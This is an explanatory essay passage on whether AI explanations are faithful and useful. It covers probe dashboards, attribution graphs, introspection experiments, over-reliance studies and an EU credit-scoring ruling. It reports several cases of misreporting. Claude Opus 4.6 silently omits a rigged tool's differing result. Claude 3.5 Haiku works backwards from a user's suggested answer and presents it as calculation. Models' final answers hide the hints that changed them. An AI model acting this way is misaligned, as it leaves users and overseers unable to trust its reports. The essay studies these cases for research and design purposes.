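In the user study, 19 people asked TalkTuner about a party outfit, a travel plan and an exercise programme. After six turns, the dashboard was right about their age group, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Across all turns, it was right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent).

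All 19 participants were adults with degrees, and 11 were women, so a program that always guessed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the probes. The study therefore cannot show that the probes work well on a varied group of real people. With so few participants, the difference between the sexes may also be partly due to chance.

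A chatbot's wrong guess about a user can still explain its answer. One man who had not mentioned his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard showed that the chatbot had taken him for a woman, and he could correct this. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day trip to the Maldives he had asked for to eight days. Nearly half of the participants discovered biased answers, and three found that the chatbot gave more detail when they set their gender to male.

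Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's guesses (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0). Ten said their trust depended on whether the guesses were correct, and discovering stereotyped answers often reduced it. Five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses, and seven worried about privacy. The study measured participants' opinions of the dashboard, not whether they got better advice. Most participants came from science or technology, so they may have enjoyed experimenting more than other users would.

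A user who knows about a wrong guess could also correct it by typing "I'm a man", although some participants preferred the buttons to writing long prompts about themselves. The dashboard's main benefit is showing people that there is a guess to correct.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *Dashboards for AI*, argue that people can benefit from seeing a few important readings from a system without knowing everything about how it works, just as drivers use a fuel gauge without understanding the engine. The two researchers would also like chatbots to show whether the model is treating a conversation as fact or fiction, if a reliable signal can be found. Some readings could do harm, though. A programmer might not want to see a chatbot's estimate of their skill, and guessing people's gender also causes problems. Viégas and Wattenberg think only long experience with real users will show what to display.

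Weaver describes a 2025 Harvard workshop where researchers worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than anything specific to the user, and that a simple display can hide how complicated the system is. They proposed testing probes on real conversations, giving users access to the traits that chatbots infer about them, and encouraging companies to open up their models. Access to these traits may matter most when a company has an interest in them. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot that works out during a friendly conversation how much a customer is willing to spend.

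## How a model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

Dashboards and autoencoders need access to a model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. But any user can ask the chatbot why it gave an answer. Addition is a good test of whether the reply is accurate, because there are several ways to add two numbers and researchers can look for the one the model used.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers traced how the model had produced 95 and found that it had used a different one.

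### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model got from one prompt to one output token. Its points are mostly features, the patterns of activity described in the last section, and its arrows show how strongly each feature raised or lowered another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to make one:

1. Researchers train a substitute for the model's neurons. It consists of features that reproduce what the neurons pass on to later layers, with as few features active as possible. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.
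2. They run the substitute on the prompt and add a correction wherever it differs from the original. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the graph leaves unexplained. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from.
3. They calculate the arrows. With the attention patterns fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. If one feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 1.5 to another, it contributes 3. If a second feature contributes −1, the total is 2.
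4. They remove the least important parts. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
5. They test the result on the original model. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original until researchers suppress some features there and see whether the output changes as predicted.

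For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it must have used the state as an intermediate step. *ADAG* (2026) has since automated the grouping and labelling, and tested this on the same kind of question.

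### Two paths to 95

The graph for 36 + 59 shows several parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92. Another path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair, which activates one for sums ending in 5.

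It takes both paths to single out one number. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. This is a simplification, since there is also a path of medium precision and each feature only makes some answers more likely than others.

| | The method the model described | The method in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 |
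| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + the carried 1 = 9 | The whole sum is near 92 |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both in parallel |

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing features in the model. When they suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because the school method gives 98 for 39 + 59. Better evidence against carrying is that the features for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly active when the last-digit path was suppressed, because in the school method the tens digit depends on the carried 1.

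The model's description was therefore partly right, because it had used a memorised fact about 6 and 9 but estimated the rest. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and it learned to add because gradient descent strengthened whatever produced the right next token.

Someone who wants to know whether 95 is correct can still use the carrying method to check it. The method soundly justifies the answer, even though it is an unfaithful explanation of how the model got there. That difference matters more to a developer who wants to predict the model's mistakes. In the simplified version above, an estimate that was off by more than 5 would give a sum with the right last digit and the wrong tens digit, even if the model could reliably describe carrying.

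The graphs also showed the model adding numbers in unexpected contexts. The same feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number was 36 and the journal began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When they built a substitute for a smaller test model and ran it without corrections, it chose the same next token as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the tokens the model was surest of. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they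 don't show why the model drew on one part of a prompt and not another. Even a practiced reader usually needs one or two hours to understand the overall picture, before testing it on the original model.

### The tool that returned 492

Claude's account of its addition was harmless because the answer was right and easy to check. In a later case, a newer model left out something the user had good reason to want to know.

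Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such conversation. The user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. Researchers had secretly rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

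The researchers first used their natural language autoencoder. Its descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question, and features for a number ending in 92 were active at the tool's result. Both sets of features affected the final answer, but the earlier set had more influence.

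The autoencoder's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. This interpretation is less certain than the finding about 491, because the autoencoder's descriptions often contain made-up details and the researchers did not use the graph to test for a plan.

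The user could not have seen the 492. According to the model's hidden instructions, tool results were hidden from users for security reasons, though the model was also supposed to report them accurately. A user who had asked for the tool would naturally assume that it had confirmed 491. Here 491 was correct, but if the tool had been right, the same behaviour would have replaced a correct result with a mistake. A sentence noting that the two figures differed, or a view of the tool's output, would have been enough, and neither requires any knowledge of the model's activations.

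### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning should be a better guide to how the model reached its answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model processes the reasoning when producing the answer, so the reasoning can affect it. But the reasoning may leave out other things that can affect the answer.

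Lindsey and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a user's answer on a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. When the user said they had worked out the answer and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true value is about 0.76. The attribution graph showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 and presented the result as a step towards the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model consistently reached the new number. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation it described, and wrong suggestions did not change its answer.

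Researchers can run a similar test on many models without looking inside them. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and others at Anthropic (not the team behind TalkTuner) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned using them less than 2 per cent of the time.

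Newer results are better but vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open models on 498 questions and collected 10,276 answers in which a model had switched to the hinted option. The share of these answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, with little connection to model size. The type of hint also mattered. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 per cent of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 35.5 per cent of those that said the model had chosen this answer before.

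These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. A second way of judging the same 10,276 answers raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case the model had no influence to acknowledge.

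The bigger problem for users may be that someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn that a hint had changed it. A rougher count based on keywords found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

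### Asking a model about its own activations

None of these tests shows whether a model can detect what is happening inside it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting concepts into a model's activations. For "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one.

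With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected word in about 20 per cent of trials. It had to report detecting something before it wrote the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections also didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Its correct reports therefore depended on its activations, which one would not expect from the addition case.

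Most attempts still failed. After an injection of "ocean", the model once replied that it noticed nothing and that the ocean was calm. Even the successful replies often included descriptions of how the thought felt, which Lindsey had no way to check.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as if the model had written it, although it made no sense there. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have used those earlier activations to judge whether it had meant to write the word, which is a kind of introspection. But researchers could also make it give a false account of its intentions by changing those activations.

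Open models give similar results. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 27B. Before post-training, the model reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been one. After post-training, the false alarms stopped, and at one setting the model detected 10.8 per cent of injections. When the researchers removed the activation pattern that produces refusals, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. They traced this detection ability to features that respond to unusual activity and suppress a default answer of "no".

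Prompts can make a large difference too. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial that it noticed anything is therefore weak evidence about what its activations contain.

Noticing a planted word is also much simpler than explaining why a model gave a particular answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a less encouraging test, in which models estimated the setting that controls how randomly the software picks their tokens. They estimated their own setting no more accurately than other models' settings, so they may have been relying on general knowledge of how such systems behave.

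In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a small amount of extra training made models far better at describing their internal features. A model trained to explain itself also did better than a different model trained to explain it, which suggests that it has some information the other model lacks. But the training needs correct explanations to learn from. Researchers can get these for some features and simple experiments, but nobody has a correct account of why a chatbot recommended one holiday over another.

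### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict what the model would do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it.

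The explanations raised the volunteers' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. The improvement is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the questions a second time, but that would not make it more justified.

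Explanations helped most when they included a rule that also applied to the second question. One volunteer learned from an explanation that American schools give free lunches only to eligible pupils, and could apply this to a question about whether all pupils were guaranteed lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led volunteers to abandon a correct prediction. Explanations also helped little when the second question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover.

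Language models used as judges gained much more from the same kind of explanations. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, averaged over a larger set of tests. So the explanations seem to contain useful information about the model's behaviour, even if the volunteers got little from it. Hong and Roth stress that this does not make the explanations faithful.

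### People misreport their reasons too

Human explanations can be unfaithful too. A person who adds 36 and 59 in their head may describe the method they learned at school, carrying the 1, without having noticed how they reached 95. This weakens Hatherley's argument that human advisers differ from AI systems because people can ask human advisers for their reasons.

A chatbot's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't match the activations. An accountant's clients want a calculation they can follow, not a description of the accountant's neurons, and Claude's description of the carrying method meets that standard. Its mismatch with the graph isn't evidence of dishonesty, since the model had probably never learned to describe the method it used.

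But chatbots aren't any more reliable just because people are unreliable too. When someone's real reasons matter, others check that person's account against their actions and the documents. If a chatbot denies that the user's opinion affected its answer, the user can check by asking again without the opinion and comparing the two answers.

The comparison with people also doesn't excuse leaving out the 492. Reporting it required no introspection, because the tool's result was in the text the model was processing. The same is true of the hints that Young's models mentioned in their reasoning but not in their answers. An accountant may not know how they added a column in their head, but if a client has asked them to use a calculator and it shows a different total, they should tell the client.

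## Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

Hong and Roth asked volunteers to predict GPT-4's next answer, but users more often have to decide whether to believe an answer it has already given. An explanation could help them decide even if it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. For example, Claude's description of carrying the 1 would help someone check a sum. An explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. Researchers use the term over-reliance for when people accept an AI system's wrong answer.

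### An experiment with answers people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared five ways of presenting an answer. They had the model DeepSeek R1 solve hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, then recruited 125 high-school graduates online to judge whether the model's answers were correct.

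The researchers wanted people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Someone who can work out the answer doesn't need an explanation, so testing them would show little about whether explanations help. Each participant saw eight answers, exactly four of which were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement, so someone who accepted every answer would have earned only half of the $2 bonus.

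Each of five groups, with 25 people in each, saw the answers in a different form:

- The answer alone.
- A one-sided explanation, in which another model, DeepSeek V3, argued that the answer was correct.
- The full reasoning that R1 had written before it answered.
- A summary of that reasoning, similar to what commercial chatbots display.
- Arguments for and against, in which DeepSeek V3 gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

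| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The middle column gives only a rough ranking of the five displays, in which arguments for and against seem to protect people best from wrong answers. (Other figures in the paper imply rates that differ from these by about a point.) Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, which makes only about 100 judgements. The standard error of a percentage is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 5 percentage points when p is 0.5 and n is 100. For the difference between two groups, it is about 7 points.

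Acceptance of wrong answers was 3.8 points higher with the one-sided explanation than with the answer alone, and 7.3 points lower with the arguments for and against. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Even the 11.1-point gap between the two explanation groups is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Palod and colleagues write that explanations "significantly" increased false trust, but they report no significance tests.

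There is better evidence that explanations made people accept more correct answers. The one-sided explanation and the full reasoning raised that acceptance rate by about 14 points, which is roughly two standard errors.

### Two ways to measure misplaced trust

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong (last column of the table). Every kind of explanation reduced false trust compared with showing the answer alone. Yet in their introduction, they say that full reasoning and one-sided explanations increased it. In a footnote, they attribute the high false trust for the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That may well be true, but it would mean the explanations gave participants some basis for judging the answers.

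The two measures can move in opposite directions. At the rates in the table, people who see only the answers would accept 60.4 of 100 correct answers and 54.2 of 100 wrong ones, so 47.3 per cent of the answers they accept would be wrong. With a one-sided explanation, they would accept 74 correct answers and 58 wrong ones, so 43.9 per cent would be wrong. They accept more wrong answers with the explanation, but the share that is wrong falls because the number of correct answers they accept grows faster.

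The best display also depends on how often the system is wrong. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, full reasoning and arguments for and against did equally well, with 60.4 per cent of judgements correct in each group. If nine answers in ten were right, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would judge 72 per cent correctly with full reasoning, 66 per cent with arguments for and against, and 59 per cent with the answer alone. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. Arguments for and against are therefore most attractive when errors are common or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

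According to the paper's abstract, this was the only display that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But full reasoning matched it in accuracy, and people who saw the summary also accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than those who saw only the answer.

Arguments against an answer may also have little substance. In one example from the study, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as a sign error, but identified none in R1's work. Such a list might make readers more careful, but it doesn't show whether this answer is wrong.

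After each answer, participants also reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it. They said it had in 56.5 per cent of cases with the full reasoning and 83 per cent of cases with a one-sided explanation, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards. When participants found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, and 55.8 per cent of their judgements were correct. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly, so their sense of having understood was a poor sign that the answer was right.

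### Agreement without better judgement

In 2021, before chatbots were common, Bansal and colleagues found that people given explanations agreed with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations were no more useful than a display of the AI's confidence. Fok and Weld, who both worked on the study, discuss this result in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023).

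Written explanations from language models have produced similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted from a short profile whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

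None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive version did not increase agreement further, perhaps because people found it overdone.

Explanations can also appear to help people spot mistakes when they only make people agree with the AI more often, since agreeing more raises people's scores if the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance (following correct advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that they affected people's responses to correct and wrong advice differently.

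*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles, found that AI advice with explanations led to better decisions than no advice. The gain over AI advice alone was small, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. Haag found no significant difference between lists of influential factors, counterfactual explanations and similar examples. Most of these explanations were for programs that sort cases into categories, so the results apply only indirectly to chatbots.

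### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Fok and Weld think these results are disappointing because most explanations don't make it easier for a person to verify the answer. In their view, an explanation can't improve a decision without doing that.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that a maze has a way through, a person must either trust it or search the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Suppose every maze has a route, the AI finds it 70 per cent of the time, and a person working alone finds it 80 per cent of the time. A person who spots every faulty route and then solves those mazes with the usual success will get 94 per cent right (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), which is better than either could do alone, even though the AI is weaker than the person.

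An explanation may help people confirm one answer but not its opposite. A valid route proves that a maze has a way through, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. If the question is which of three exits is closest, the route to one exit isn't enough to answer it, but the shortest routes to all three would be.

The same kind of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If a user asks where Einstein was born, an AI might answer "Ulm" and highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, which is all the reader needs. If an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader can see why the label is plausible. But the label is wrong if the review ends by calling the film terrible, as it does in Fok and Weld's example.

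Fok and Weld tested their idea against 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five of these, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The tasks were solving mazes, answering trivia questions, finding facts in Wikipedia and two kinds of multiple-choice test in which people could question the AI. In 21 of the other 24 results, people and AI together did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

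This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The experiment by Palod and colleagues fits the pattern quite well. They deliberately chose people who could not check the answers, and even with the best displays, those people were wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

Fok and Weld argue that it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful when a user is making a single decision. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, puts more weight on faithfulness because an unfaithful explanation can hide how a model tends to fail. These views can both be right, since Sun is concerned with how a model behaves in general rather than with a single answer.

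Fok and Weld also argue that people's reliance on AI should be judged by whether they chose the source more likely to be right, not only by the outcome. If an AI is right 99.999 per cent of the time and a person is right 60 per cent of the time, accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. People in these experiments may struggle to meet that standard, because researchers often make the AI much less reliable than usual without telling them.

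### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source gives users something to check, and there is some evidence that it helps. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered half of them wrongly. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both or neither:

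| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, only the one-sided explanation did so, and its effect on wrong answers could be due to chance. Sources increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant.

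Of the 308 participants, though, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open any. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening a source may explain only part of the difference. The sources were relevant and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's links.

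Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil said that the country had 213 million people and the continent 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues didn't plan the contradictions, and only three questions had them, so some of the gap may be due to the questions. Still, the result shows that explanations have a real advantage over an answer of "yes" on its own, because readers can check them for contradictions.

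In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. On the same screen, participants could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on. They named these documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not it gave an explanation. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to turn to the documents.

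These findings are partly people's own reports of what they found useful, and Palod and colleagues' results give reason to treat such reports with caution. In a small pilot study, the first few participants often read the documents and ignored the AI, because they had plenty of time and could judge the claim themselves. Warren and colleagues then added a time limit and changed the task so that participants would pay attention to the AI. When the evidence is short and clear, finding it may be the most useful thing an AI does.

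### Confidence scores

A system can also display how likely its answer is to be right. Such a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers marked "80 per cent" are correct. The score can help users decide which answers to check, though it doesn't give a reason for any of them.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers carry a confidence score of 95 per cent and half a score of 60 per cent, and the scores are well calibrated. A user who accepts every answer will be right 77.5 per cent of the time. A user who can answer 75 per cent of questions correctly without help can reach (95 + 75) / 2, or 85 per cent, by accepting the high-scoring answers and working out the rest, as long as the low-scoring questions are no harder than usual for that user. A user who could get no more than 60 per cent of those questions right would not gain accuracy by working them out, but might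 still find it useful to know that the answers were doubtful.

Experiments on showing people an AI's uncertainty have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues report that in their earlier work, information about an AI's uncertainty led to better decisions than its prediction alone. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right from wrong among answers with similar scores. They also cite research showing that language models often overstate their confidence when asked for it, so a percentage that a chatbot writes into its answer is not enough. Developers would have to compare the scores with actual results on the kinds of questions users ask.

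### What a chatbot should show

A chatbot should first show what the user needs to check the answer. For a factual claim, it should put the relevant passage and the name of its source next to the answer. A bare link is less useful because most people won't open it. Warren and colleagues' study left out the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were. For a calculation, the chatbot should show steps the user can repeat and the actual output of any tool it used, which would have revealed the 492 that Claude left out. In some fields, such as mathematical proof, a program can check the answer.

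Developers should probably give less space to fluent arguments for an answer than they usually do now. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing users an explanation as well as sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent. It also raised acceptance of correct answers from 73.4 to 79.9 per cent, so hiding explanations has a drawback when a system is usually right. One compromise is to show the answer and the evidence first and let users open the explanation. Developers could also use a program to flag contradictions between the explanation and the answer.

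Checking also takes time. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes on a question with sources and 0.89 minutes on one without. The extra half minute is worth spending to check the dose of a medicine, but few people would want to spend it on every trivia question.

If the user cannot check an answer, a confidence score that developers have tested is a reasonable substitute. Arguments for and against the answer are also worth trying, preferably from a model that has to point to a specific weakness, but there is still little evidence that they help. If a mistake would have serious consequences and the chatbot has neither evidence nor a tested score, it should say so and suggest where the user could confirm the answer.

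Developers should choose between such displays by counting how many right and wrong answers people accept with each. Asking users which display is most helpful could lead to a bad choice, as thumbs-up ratings did with flattery. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people called the one-sided explanation helpful most often, and they also accepted the most wrong answers with it.

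## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

A chatbot user who doubts an answer can ask for sources or ignore it, but someone a company has scored may see only the refusal. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores. CK asked how the company had reached this result, and her request eventually came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in her position have a right to an explanation.

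CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 generally bars organisations from leaving a decision entirely to a computer if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or the person has consented, but it must then let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and, if it makes automated decisions of this kind, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

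The phone operator turned CK down, but the scoring company also had duties to her. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had held that a scoring company can itself be making the automated decision (*The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary on cdbf.ch).

### What the company told her

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data about her equally. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), this score made her look very creditworthy. Yet the assessment that led to the refusal of her phone contract had apparently rated her unable to pay €10 a month, so even a perfect explanation of the score would not have explained the refusal.

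Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to tell her more. The company challenged the order, arguing that the rest was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still gave her no further information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, refused because it thought the company had already told her enough.

CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

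### Why neither a formula nor a vague summary is enough

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of both the scoring procedure and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise and easy to follow, and having a complicated system does not excuse a company from giving one.

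The judges ruled that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because the explanation is supposed to help people contest the decision. A customer given the complete formula for a score with 200 weighted inputs might still not notice that one wrongly recorded bill had caused the refusal.

CK couldn't tell from a summary as vague as "We gave your data equal weight" which facts had helped or hurt her, so she had nothing to dispute. The summary was also inconsistent with the refusal. The CJEU held that if the company had produced two conflicting results, it had to explain the difference.

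The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful. A plausible paragraph written by a language model about each refusal would probably not be enough unless someone had checked it against the scoring system. The customer may also need to see the data, which she can request under another part of Article 15. Learning that her payment history counted against her is of little use if she can't see that it includes someone else's unpaid bill.

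The judgment does not mention whether the score came from a learned system. The company's secrecy kept CK from getting an explanation, and it would have done so even if the score had come from a very short formula.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if this would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU found that such a general rule conflicts with the GDPR. A company that wants to keep part of its method secret must show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The authority or court can also compare the company's explanation with the formula.

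*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, treats this as only a first step and points out that consumers still have no direct right to learn how heavily a company weights each fact about them.

The ruling left the Vienna court to decide what the company must tell CK, more than five years after she had first won. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, explains that the CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court.

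### A counterfactual explanation by hand

The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. The consumer-law post presents this suggestion as a requirement.

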